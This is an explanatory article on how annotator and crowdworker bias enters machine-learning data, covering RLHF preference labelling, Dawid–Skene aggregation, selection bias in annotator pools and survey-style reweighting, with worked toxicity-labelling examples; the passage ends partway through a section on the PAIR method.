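# Bias from Crowdworkers and Study Participants in Machine Learning

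## How human judgments enter machine learning, and what counts as bias in them

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and for many tasks people have to supply the answers. They mark which comments are abusive, choose the better of two chatbot replies, or judge whether a translation reads well. Developers train a model to reproduce these judgments and then test it against more of them. People who assign such labels, ratings or preferences are called annotators. Crowdworkers are annotators or study participants recruited through an online platform and paid by the task or by the hour. Bias from these people is the systematic effect of their backgrounds, opinions and blind spots on the data and, through the data, on the finished system.

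Researchers disagree about how large the effect is and what counts as bias. When two annotators label the same comment differently, one may have misread it or been tired, or they may disagree about what is rude. Developers who treat every such case as error will handle the data differently from those who take the disagreement seriously.

### Where the judgments enter

In a hypothetical example, a company that runs a news site wants software to catch abusive comments. It collects several thousand comments and asks five annotators whether each one is toxic, which the instructions define as rude enough to drive people out of the discussion. One comment, under a story about interest rates, reads "Another village genius explains the economy to us." Three annotators label it toxic and two do not. Most training methods use a single label per comment, so the company aggregates the five labels into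 one, here by majority vote. "Toxic" becomes the comment's ground truth, the label that counts as correct from then on. Unless someone stores the individual answers, there is no record that two annotators disagreed.

Chatbots learn from human judgments differently. Suppose a user pastes the comment into a chatbot and asks for help with a reply. The model drafts several replies, an annotator picks the best, and the choice becomes preference data. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Next, they train a reward model, which learns to score any output by the annotators' criteria. Finally, they adjust the chatbot towards outputs that score well.

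How a company collects judgments determines how much one person's taste counts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, according to Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of five AI companies' published documentation. OpenAI then split each ranking into all its pairs, so one person's ordering of nine replies could yield 36 comparisons. Anthropic showed annotators two replies at a time that year, and it published about 160,000 of the resulting choices.

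People's judgments are also used to evaluate the classifier. The company sets some comments aside, has people label them, and reports how often the classifier agrees with those labels. If the same annotator pool, meaning everyone who labelled a given dataset, supplied both the training and test labels, a bias shared by the pool will not lower the score, and a classifier that has learned the bias will score higher because of it.

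Chatbot prompts rarely have one right answer, so developers ask people to rate the replies. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Rating model outputs made up about half of the recorded uses of annotators in 2022–2025, more than building datasets did, and papers that used annotators for rating described them less fully. Annotators' instructions can also change between training and testing. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

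More recently, human judgments have also entered machine learning through written criteria. Software can automatically check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write criteria for judging such work, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports (the title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). A former journalist who goes by Katya in the article joined several hundred people on one project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. These written judgments can have a wider effect than a single label because developers can apply the same list to any number of answers.

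In a user study, researchers study the participants themselves. They might give moderators the toxicity classifier and record whether they trust its output on the village comment. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish between information from a crowdworker and information about the crowdworker. Tagging parts of speech for a training set is a job the research team could have done itself. But when crowdworkers each write seven truths and seven lies so that researchers can compare deception by age and gender, they stand in for a wider population. A skewed group of crowdworkers distorts the labels in the tagging job and the conclusion about people in general in the deception study.

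### Who does the work

For years, the people who labelled data were usually crowdworkers from marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Appen or Prolific. Academic researchers now rely on them less. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found crowdsourcing in 46.7% of annotation tasks from 2018–2021 and in 25.0% from 2022–2025. Over the same time, the share done by students, experts, hired assistants and other specified groups rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share done by the researchers themselves rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. A language model extracted these figures from the papers, and it did about as well as human readers on a hand-checked sample. The audit covers one family of conferences, and only papers whose titles or abstracts mention annotation, so it is a guide to academic NLP but weak evidence about AI companies.

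Companies in richer countries send much of their labelling abroad. Some of the workers have jobs with outsourcing firms, call centres or start-ups, but *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most are independent contractors on microtask platforms such as Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and ClickWorker. Big technology companies also outsource work within the United States, through chains of contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 of these US workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

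Professionals are the newest group. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths among them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar brokers and puts the top rates at $150 an hour or more. Professional knowledge does not settle every judgment these workers must make. In 凤凰网's account, Katya's next assignment was to judge chatbot conversations on criteria that included suitable tone, and many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

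No current demographic figures seem to exist for this workforce as a whole. The most detailed company figures date from 2022. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, and Chalkidis reports that they were split almost evenly between men and women, that three-quarters were under 35, and that nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's annotators all lived in the United States; 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, give no comparable figures, and Anthropic's later documents mention only the platforms that manage such workers. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), every company in the first edition of this yearly disclosure ranking, in 2023, was opaque about data labour.

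Academic authors disclose little more. In 2022–2025, they reported annotators' ages for 7.3% of the tasks in the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, gender for 8.3% and political orientation for 0.7%. They reported education for 47.0%, but the auditors counted it as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. For most datasets, then, an outsider cannot check whether the pool resembles the target population, the people whose judgments the dataset should represent.

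### What goes into a single label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, in the way that survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. A person who watched three hours of television a day may report two in one interview and four in the next. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item instead of the person. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is then

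Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the item's true value, βⱼ its difficulty, ρᵢ the annotator's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ momentary noise.

Suppose for now that the village comment really is toxic. It is difficult to label because it is sarcastic. Without the rest of the thread, even a careful reader may take "genius" as praise, and this pushes every annotator towards the same wrong answer. A stable tendency belongs to one person, such as an annotator who doesn't recognize irony and will keep labeling sarcastic comments as non-toxic. Momentary noise is a mistake the same person would not repeat, such as a wrong click at the end of a long shift.

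Labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic" can't be added, so the sum is taken on a hidden scale, and a standard function converts the total into the probability of a correct label. In a made-up example, an easy comment scores 2 on a log-odds scale, which gives an annotator an 88% chance of labelling it correctly. If the comment is sarcastic, the score drops by 1.5 to 0.5, and the chance falls to 62%. For an annotator who often misses irony, the score drops by another 1 to −0.5, and the chance falls to 38%.

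Adding annotators solves only part of the problem. Averaging many people's labels cancels out momentary noise, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of labeling or any tendency the annotators share. Majority voting can even make labels less accurate. If five independent annotators each have a 62% chance of being right, their majority is right 72% of the time, but if each has a 38% chance, the majority is right only 28% of the time.

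Chew and colleagues add a further term for cases where the comment may not have one true label. Annotator i's own truth about item j becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the value the population shares and δᵢⱼ is that person's stable departure from it. For example, an annotator who grew up in a village might read the comment as contempt for rural people, while another reads it as ordinary teasing. Neither is tired or has missed the sarcasm, and both would stand by their answers if shown them two months later. Difficulty, tendency and noise then act on top of each person's own truth.

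Three common terms in this field correspond to parts of the formula. Label noise (σ) is unsystematic error. Annotator bias is a systematic difference between the labels a person or pool gives and the labels the task was meant to collect; the simplest case is a stable tendency (ρ). Human label variation (δ) is disagreement between annotators who each hold a defensible reading of the item.

ρ and δ are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Chew and colleagues list a strict or permissive labelling style among the stable tendencies, yet their example of differing truths is a pair of annotators with different thresholds for offence. The two differ in whether annotators uphold their own label when they see it again, but few datasets include such a review. Chew and colleagues fitted the model to only one dataset, of 500 sentence pairs with four annotators, and found traces of every term.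 They also offer a test of whether a task has one truth or several.

### Bias relative to a purpose

No one observes μ directly, so someone has to decide what it is. We can't say that a label deviates from μ until someone has said what the labels are for. Coyne separates three roles that an annotator might have, and the label on the village comment would be judged differently in each. Suppose the annotator who reads the comment as only teasing marks it "not toxic".

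Annotators may apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle. If company policy treats mockery of someone's origins as toxic, an annotator who labels such mockery non-toxic has made an error, and the company can overrule the label. InstructGPT's designers largely used annotators this way. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for applicants.

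Annotators may instead supply evidence about a question of fact. The company defines a toxic comment as one rude enough to drive people away, so whether a comment is toxic depends on how readers react. If villagers do leave the site over such remarks, the "not toxic" label is wrong whatever the company's policy, and an annotator from a village may be better placed to judge. For this kind of question, Coyne thinks a wide range of annotators matters more than proportional representation, because people are often best at noticing the harms that affect them.

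But the company may want to know what its readers consider toxic. If 40% of them see only teasing, the same label is a real opinion, and deleting it makes the result wrong. The output should be a percentage. The makeup of the pool can then bias the result, for instance if it contains no villagers, even if every label is correct.

In the remaining role, annotators have authority, like members of a small legislature. Their labels count because of who they are, and designers have reason to follow the labels even when they disagree with them. The "not toxic" label is now a vote, so it can be outvoted but can't be mistaken. According to Coyne, the annotators must be a random or representative selection of the population, not just whoever was online that week, and the designers probably have to consent to being bound.

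Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role in Coyne's scheme | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels; agreement between annotators | One answer per item |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Usually one answer per item |
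| Evidence about a community's opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Neither check fits | The share of people behind each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Open to argument; majority rule is the usual start |

A developer that says its annotators represent the public, but drops those who disagree with its staff, has removed the independence that claim depends on. Vague instructions cause similar damage that is harder to notice. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this wording left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Katya had even less to go on. 凤凰网 reports that her managers would call the AI company only "the client".

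Coyne would use a different basis for each kind of question: the designers' judgment for style, evidence about the facts for medical doses, community opinion for offensiveness, and representative authority for political controversy. Coyne concedes that weighing these answers against each other within one model remains an unsolved problem.

Researchers take four main views of annotator bias. Some hold that each item has a true label, and that statistics can estimate each annotator's errors and remove them. Others locate the bias in who took part, and would recruit or reweight annotators until the pool matches the target population. Perspectivists regard much of the disagreement among annotators as human label variation and want datasets and models to keep it. A fourth group blames the task itself, meaning the instructions, categories and working conditions that designers choose, and would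 correct those before correcting the annotators.

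## The view that annotators make errors that can be estimated and removed

Many labelling tasks have a right answer. For example, a recording either contains a barking dog or doesn't, and "semi-skimmed 2L" on a till receipt means milk regardless of who reads it. When two annotators disagree about such an item, at least one has made a mistake, and it is fair to overrule that person. For these tasks, it makes sense to treat labels as imperfect readings of one correct answer and look for the best way to combine them.

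Collecting several labels for each item and taking the majority is an inexpensive way to find the correct answer. If five annotators each label 80% of items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes the crowd labels that Microsoft buys for its search engine, Bing, as relatively cheap and therefore very popular, though prone to spam and disagreement. Even so, *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points to research from 2008 in which crowdworkers matched experts on several language tasks, such as putting events in order and judging how similar two words are.

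Majority voting wastes information because a careless annotator's label counts as much as a careful one's. A company could test every annotator on items with known answers, but experts have to supply those answers. Alternatively, it could estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

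Their model has two sets of unknown numbers. The prior, π, gives the share of items in each class, for example 20% toxic and 80% harmless. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, C, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. A strict annotator might label 98% of toxic comments as toxic but also 25% of harmless ones. A lenient annotator would miss more toxic comments but mislabel fewer harmless ones, and the two could still have the same overall accuracy score.

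If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the most probable labels. Since we know neither, the method alternates:

1. Make a first guess at the labels, usually from the votes. If three of four annotators say "toxic", treat the comment as 75% toxic.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses to fill in the confusion matrices, and average the guesses to get the prior.
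3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 multiplies the prior by one entry from each annotator's matrix. For item i and class k,

pᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, ℓᵢ₁) × C₂(k, ℓᵢ₂) × …

where ℓᵢ₁ is the first annotator's label for the item. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

Suppose four annotators label 1,000 comments, half of them toxic. Three are careful and get 90% right in both classes. The fourth clicks at random, and the company doesn't know who that is. On about 135 comments, one careful annotator disagrees with the other two and the random click happens to side with the odd one out. The result is a two–two tie, which a majority vote can't settle. The accuracy estimates change as follows:

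| After round | Each careful annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 63% |
| 2 | 87% | 53% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% |

The careless annotator looks better than chance at first because their random votes helped form the labels used for scoring. As those votes lose weight, the advantage disappears. When votes tie, the model then gives odds of 9 to 1 to the side with two careful annotators, and that side is right 90% of the time.

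The gain can be larger when annotators make different errors on different classes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with 1,500 items and three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Giving each annotator one overall reliability weight did no better than majority voting.

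### When most annotators share a blind spot

This example again assumes that the comment about the "village genius" really is toxic. Five annotators label 1,000 comments, of which 100 are openly abusive, 100 are sarcastic sneers at rural people, and 800 are harmless. Four of the annotators grew up in cities and mistake every sarcastic comment for friendly teasing, but label the rest correctly. The fifth grew up in a village, recognizes the contempt, and labels every comment correctly.

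At the start, each sarcastic comment counts as 20% toxic because one annotator in five said so. One round later the figure is 0.1%, and it keeps falling. The model settles on these estimates:

| | Toxic comments caught: true rate | Toxic comments caught: estimate | Harmless comments flagged: true rate | Harmless comments flagged: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
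| The fifth | 100% | 100% | 0% | 11% |

The fifth annotator, the only one who caught the sarcasm, was right every time, yet the model counts half of that person's "toxic" labels as false alarms. A company that used these scores to drop its worst annotator would drop this one.

The model wrongly assumes conditional independence, which means that once an item's true label is known, one annotator's mistake gives no information about whether another made the same mistake. If four people each independently missed half of all toxic comments, all four would miss a given toxic comment only one time in sixteen. Here, all four missed the same 100 comments. Under the independence assumption, it is far more likely that the comments were harmless and one person was too strict. Hiring more annotators with the same background would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong conclusion.

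Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes independence can get a constant fraction of items wrong however many judges there are, even when every judge is better than chance. This happens because the method counts shared errors as strong evidence. Their model adds terms for pairs of judges who tend to vote together, and it improved on the older methods in tests with six language models as judges.

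Such a model could detect that the four city annotators always vote alike and count their votes as one. But that would leave one vote against another, with no way to tell from the votes alone which is right.

Modelling item difficulty doesn't solve this either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension that gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A hard comment can then bring every annotator's chance of a correct label close to one half, but the model still treats their errors on that comment as independent.

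Dawid–Skene can also assign far too much certainty to a label when a comment has no single answer. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a comment toxic and 40 don't, and the model estimates everyone's accuracy at 80%. With equal priors, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes more generally that Dawid–Skene collapses the spread of labels, which some training methods need.

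### Estimating social bias

The basic model treats annotators as unconnected individuals. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, wanted to use what annotators of the same age, gender or first language have in common. Their model, GroupAnno, splits an annotator's error rate into parts:

annotator's rate = average rate + effects of the person's groups + individual effect

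It does this once for sensitivity, the share of toxic comments that the annotator flags, and once for specificity, the share of harmless comments that the annotator does not flag. The group effects help most with new annotators, because ten labels reveal little about one person, but the model can also use what it has learned about others in the same groups. The model trains a text classifier at the same time and uses the classifier's prediction in place of a fixed prior.

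Liu and colleagues first tested GroupAnno on two artificial datasets, with 40 simulated annotators and four labels per item. Majority voting recovered 73% and 75% of the true labels, the best rival methods recovered 91% and 92%, and GroupAnno recovered 92% and 93%. Most of the improvement over majority voting therefore came from modelling individual annotators, which older methods already did. The simulation also favoured GroupAnno, because the researchers generated the labels from its assumptions. Some of the simulated group effects were extreme, with one group's specificity set at 0.3.

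The real data were Wikipedia comments, with 115,864 labelled for personal attacks and aggression and 159,686 labelled for toxicity. About ten annotators labelled each comment. The classifiers were compared on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of toxic comments a classifier finds with the share of its flagged comments that are toxic. GroupAnno beat majority voting by 0.008 to 0.013 and the best rival by 0.004 to 0.008, though the confidence intervals for GroupAnno and the best rival overlapped.

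We can't tell from this test whether GroupAnno removed group bias, because there was no independent ground truth. Liu and colleagues tested only on comments where more than 80% of annotators agreed, and treated the majority label as correct. This excluded the comments on which groups disagree most. They also used 2,483 statements from meetings, with five annotators who settled the correct labels for 762 of them by discussion. GroupAnno recovered 82.5% of these labels, compared with 82.3% for the best rival and 78.6% for majority voting. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it would not correct a bias that all five annotators shared.

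GroupAnno would not correct the label on the village comment. Even if its input showed that four annotators came from cities, it would still multiply their probabilities as if each vote were independent evidence. It also has no outside standard for deciding which group is biased, so it can rate a small group as unreliable when that group sees something real.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, proposed a test that needs neither a majority nor a known answer. An annotator rates "Women are such hypocrites" and, much later in the same job, "Men are such hypocrites". Someone who gives both the same label counts as unbiased on gender. Over n such pairs, the bias score is

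(1/n) × Σ |label of original − label of swapped version|

If an annotator rates three pairs 4 and 2, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4, the differences are 2, 0 and 1, and the score is 1. A company could then discard annotators who score above some threshold or give their labels less weight.

Annotators who notice the pairing may adjust their answers, so Ghai and colleagues suggest disguising it. In their example, annotators rate from 1 to 5 how likely a convict is to reoffend. One profile describes Melvin Stewart, who is 44 and Black, and the other describes William Mulligan, who is 43 and White. Both have the same charge and criminal record. The paper is a proposal and reports no data or results.

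The method is attractive mainly because it could expose a prejudice shared by the whole pool. But it would miss the four city annotators if they found "city genius" as harmless as "village genius", and someone who labelled everything toxic would get a perfect score. Taking the absolute difference also counts ordinary inconsistency as bias. An annotator who rates the same text 3 once and 4 later would score above zero without any prejudice, so the company should include some unaltered repeats for comparison. Swapped sentences also may not always deserve the same label, since an insult may do more harm to one group than to another.

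### Catching bias during collection

Companies can also try to keep bad labels out of the data, most simply by filtering workers by their record on the platform. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that requesters commonly demand 5,000 accepted tasks, which takes a newcomer more than two months of work. It also found that a lower threshold could still produce high-quality labels on two language tasks, although the pattern depended on the task. A good record shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but it is weak evidence of that person's opinions or of blind spots those clients shared.

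To check each annotator's work on the current job, the company mixes in gold questions, whose answers it already knows. These catch random clicking and misunderstood instructions, and can also improve the statistical estimates. For *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual test set, the researchers fixed the known answers within Dawid–Skene and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates. But as Ghai and colleagues point out, gold answers carry the biases of the experts who write them.

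Even correct gold answers may not repair the combined labels. Suppose the company supplies the right answer for 50 of the 100 sarcastic comments and holds those answers fixed in the model. The model then estimates that the four city annotators miss about a third of toxic comments, but it still gives each remaining sarcastic comment only a 4% chance of being toxic, because four independent misses on one comment would be unlikely. A person who looked at the gold results by type of comment would see that the four annotators miss every sarcastic one.

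Draws and colleagues created a 12-question checklist for finding problems before data collection starts. Each question covers one cognitive bias, meaning a general tendency towards irrational judgment under uncertainty. For example, the checklist asks whether annotators can see other people's ratings, whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones, and whether existing beliefs could influence their judgment. They applied it to 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018–2020 and could not rule out anchoring, the reference-point problem, in 81% of them. Only eight of the papers discussed cognitive biases. The checklist identifies risks, but researchers still have to measure whether they matter.

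In a pilot study, Draws and colleagues asked 109 crowdworkers whether search results supported or opposed zoos and social networking sites. The workers had approval rates of at least 95%, and the job included attention checks. Even so, workers tended to see their own opinions in the results, with a correlation of 0.27 between a worker's stance and average label. A worker's first label also correlated with their later ones at 0.31. The researchers took this as a sign of anchoring, though it could also come from workers who lean the same way throughout.

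For the main study, the researchers dropped ambiguous results and set stricter requirements for workers. Agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and neither correlation was detectable. We can't tell which change helped, and with 56 workers the evidence that the biases had gone was weak. Dropping ambiguous items is also a problem when a classifier will have to label such items in use.

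Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018), in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, designed a task to isolate the effect of workers' opinions. Workers follow written rules to label the wording of statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion, as "biased" or "neutral". They then say how far they agree with a central claim on each topic. If workers tend to label statements neutral when they agree with them, their opinions have overridden the rules. Hube and colleagues proposed balancing workers with opposing opinions, making them aware of their bias, or discounting the most biased.

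The experiments followed in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019). *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (Rahmani and Yang, 2021) reports that they showed that workers with strong opinions produce biased labels and that the approach to reducing this bias is promising. More recent work also suggests that awareness can change labels. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to consider how their social position shaped their judgments of fairness. Some revised their judgments, though not necessarily to more accurate ones, and others withdrew from the exercise.

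Comparing workers' opinions with their labels also requires workers whose opinions differ. If every worker takes the same side on a topic, there are no opposing groups to compare, and a strong shared bias can go unnoticed.

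## The view that the annotator pool is a skewed sample

Pollsters have long dealt with biases shared by a whole group of respondents, and they look for the cause in who took part. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) urge machine-learning researchers to learn from survey methods. They imagine a survey of how many US adults lack health insurance. If the researchers hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms, they will find too few uninsured people, because people with insurance are more likely to be there. The estimate will be wrong even if every respondent answers carefully and honestly.

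On this view, a dataset of opinions is a kind of poll. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) formalizes this. Let p be the share of a population that would prefer reply B to reply A. If m annotators are drawn at random from that population, the share who choose B equals p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. This no longer holds if the annotators come from a different population.

The comparison with polls is inexact because, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out, developers rarely need the percentage for a single comment. They want a model that learns from thousands of comments and predicts labels for new ones, so errors that go in different directions do limited harm. But a skewed pool tends to make the same error on every comment of a certain type. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter expect this to matter less for telling cats from dogs than for judging what is offensive or helpful.

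### From a skewed pool to a skewed label

Suppose that the comment about the "village genius" has no single correct label and the news site wants to know what its readers think. Half of them grew up in cities and half in villages. Of the city readers, 30% find the comment toxic, and of the village readers, 70% do, so the figure for all readers is 50%. The annotator pool, however, is 80% city people and 20% village people. It flags the comment

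0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of the time.

No annotator has been careless. With 100 annotators from this pool, the company would get an estimate of 38% with a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000, the standard error would fall to half a point, but the estimate would still be wrong because the pool is skewed.

Majority voting enlarges the gap. With five annotators chosen at random, the chance that at least three flag the comment is 50% for a representative pool and 28% for the skewed pool, so a 12-point difference in opinion becomes a 22-point difference in labels. With 101 annotators, the chance that a majority from the skewed pool flag the comment falls below 1%, and the difference in labels grows to almost 50 points.

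Eckman, Plank and Kreuter define selection bias as a correlation between people's propensity to take part and their propensity to give a certain label. The size of the bias is

covariance of participation rate and flagging rate ÷ average participation rate

If four in every 1,000 city readers and one in every 1,000 village readers become annotators, the covariance is −0.0003 and the average participation rate is 0.0025. Dividing the covariance by the average rate gives −0.12, the same 12 points. The covariance would be zero if the two groups had equal participation rates or equal flagging rates, so a lopsided pool is harmless when the groups agree. The three authors give the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, and who may be both more willing to label photos of possible parking violations and quicker to see a violation.

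Annotator pools are skewed in ways that depend on where the company recruits. InstructGPT's annotators were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. According to research from 2012, Mechanical Turk workers were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which more than 60% of US crowdworkers were women, while crowdworkers in most other countries were disproportionately men. One suggested reason is that work from home attracts American parents who are looking after children.

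### Recruiting a different pool

A company could try to make the groups label alike, for example with more varied examples in the instructions, feedback on test items or training in implicit bias. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider this expensive and hard to scale. It also suits only tasks where the differences are mistakes. If the groups hold different opinions, as respondents to a poll do, training them to agree would remove what the task is meant to measure.

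The alternative is to change who takes part. A random sample of the population would solve the problem, but many people have no interest in labelling data, and representative samples are increasingly hard to recruit, even for established surveys. The practical substitute is quota recruitment, in which the company sets a target for each group, say 50 city people and 50 village people, and recruits until it has filled both. In the example, this brings the pool's answer back to 50%, but only if the villagers who sign up for online piecework think like those who don't, which a quota can't guarantee.

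Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. Its designers aim for rough gender balance and for at least 10% of annotators to be over 65. They set no quotas for race or ethnicity, because the annotators come from several parts of the world. They admit only people with direct experience of online harassment, broadly defined, and reject anyone who fails to label a few plainly toxic tweets as toxic.

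That pool would provide good evidence about what hurts the people most often attacked online, but it would represent public opinion poorly because the designers expect people who have faced harassment to flag more tweets. Quotas for age and gender don't change that, so a company has to decide before recruiting whether it wants to learn what hurts those people or what the public thinks.

### Reweighting the labels

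If the company already has its labels, it can use post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. A group's weight is

share of the population ÷ share of the pool

City annotators get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and village annotators get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted result is 0.8 × 0.625 × 30% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 70% = 50%.

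Here, a villager's label counts four times as much as a city annotator's, whereas the Dawid–Skene model discounted the lone village annotator. The right treatment depends on whether the disagreement is a mistake or a difference of opinion, which neither method can determine.

The weights also depend on the choice of target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed American users of AI assistants through Prolific and weighted them to match AI users in age and education. It didn't use the usual target, all adults, because that would have pushed the results towards the profile of people who don't use AI. A toxicity classifier has several plausible targets, such as the site's readers, the whole country, or the people the comments are about. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter left this question for later work, and Eckman's 2025 keynote still listed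 it as unanswered.

A company must also know which attributes matter. If it weights its pool by gender, and the share of women is the same among its city and village annotators, the estimate stays at 38%. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Weighting corrects only the bias that comes from the weighting variables, and the annotators in each group may still differ from the people they represent.

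Sometimes no census records what share of the population has the relevant attribute, such as ties to a particular community. Díaz and colleagues describe a project on Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago, where annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students trained in social work. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary attributes such as age or race predict labels well enough to be useful.

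### When a group is small

Weighting reduces precision because a few people's answers count for a lot. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is each person's weight. For 100 annotators in the 80/20 pool it is 64, so the weighted result is roughly as precise as one from 64 equally weighted annotators.

The loss grows as the company adds attributes, because each combination of age, education, region and so on forms its own cell. In the survey analysed in *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017), most cells contained few or none of the 2,002 respondents. Researchers often merge such cells arbitrarily. Raking doesn't require every cell to be filled. It adjusts the weights to match the population's ages, then its education levels, and repeats both steps until the weighted sample matches on both.

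Another solution is multilevel regression with post-stratification, which *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) calls the default for estimates below national level. A statistical model estimates each group's answer, partly from the other groups' answers, and the researchers then weight these estimates by population share. If the pool contains only two village annotators and both flag the comment, the model estimates that fewer than 100% of villagers would flag it, because it pulls the figure towards the average.

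This makes the estimate steadier but can bring back the bias. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) shows that, in a simple version of the model, the estimate for a very small group moves towards the unweighted average of the whole sample. In the example, a model with too few villagers would largely return the skewed 38% average it was supposed to correct.

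Labelling is also harder than polling because a pollster asks everyone the same questions, while a company usually shows each comment to only a few annotators. Five people drawn at random from the 80/20 pool include no villager about a third of the time, and reweighting cannot recover the missing opinion. When exactly one of the five is a villager, that person's label carries half the total weight. A company that plans to reweight should therefore reserve places for each group among the annotators of every comment, as well as in the pool overall.

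### Copying labels to match a population

A report on readers' opinions needs only a weighted percentage, but a classifier learns from individual examples, so its training has to incorporate the weights. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this by copying labels. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. If a group's rounded weight is 2, each of its labels goes into the training data twice.

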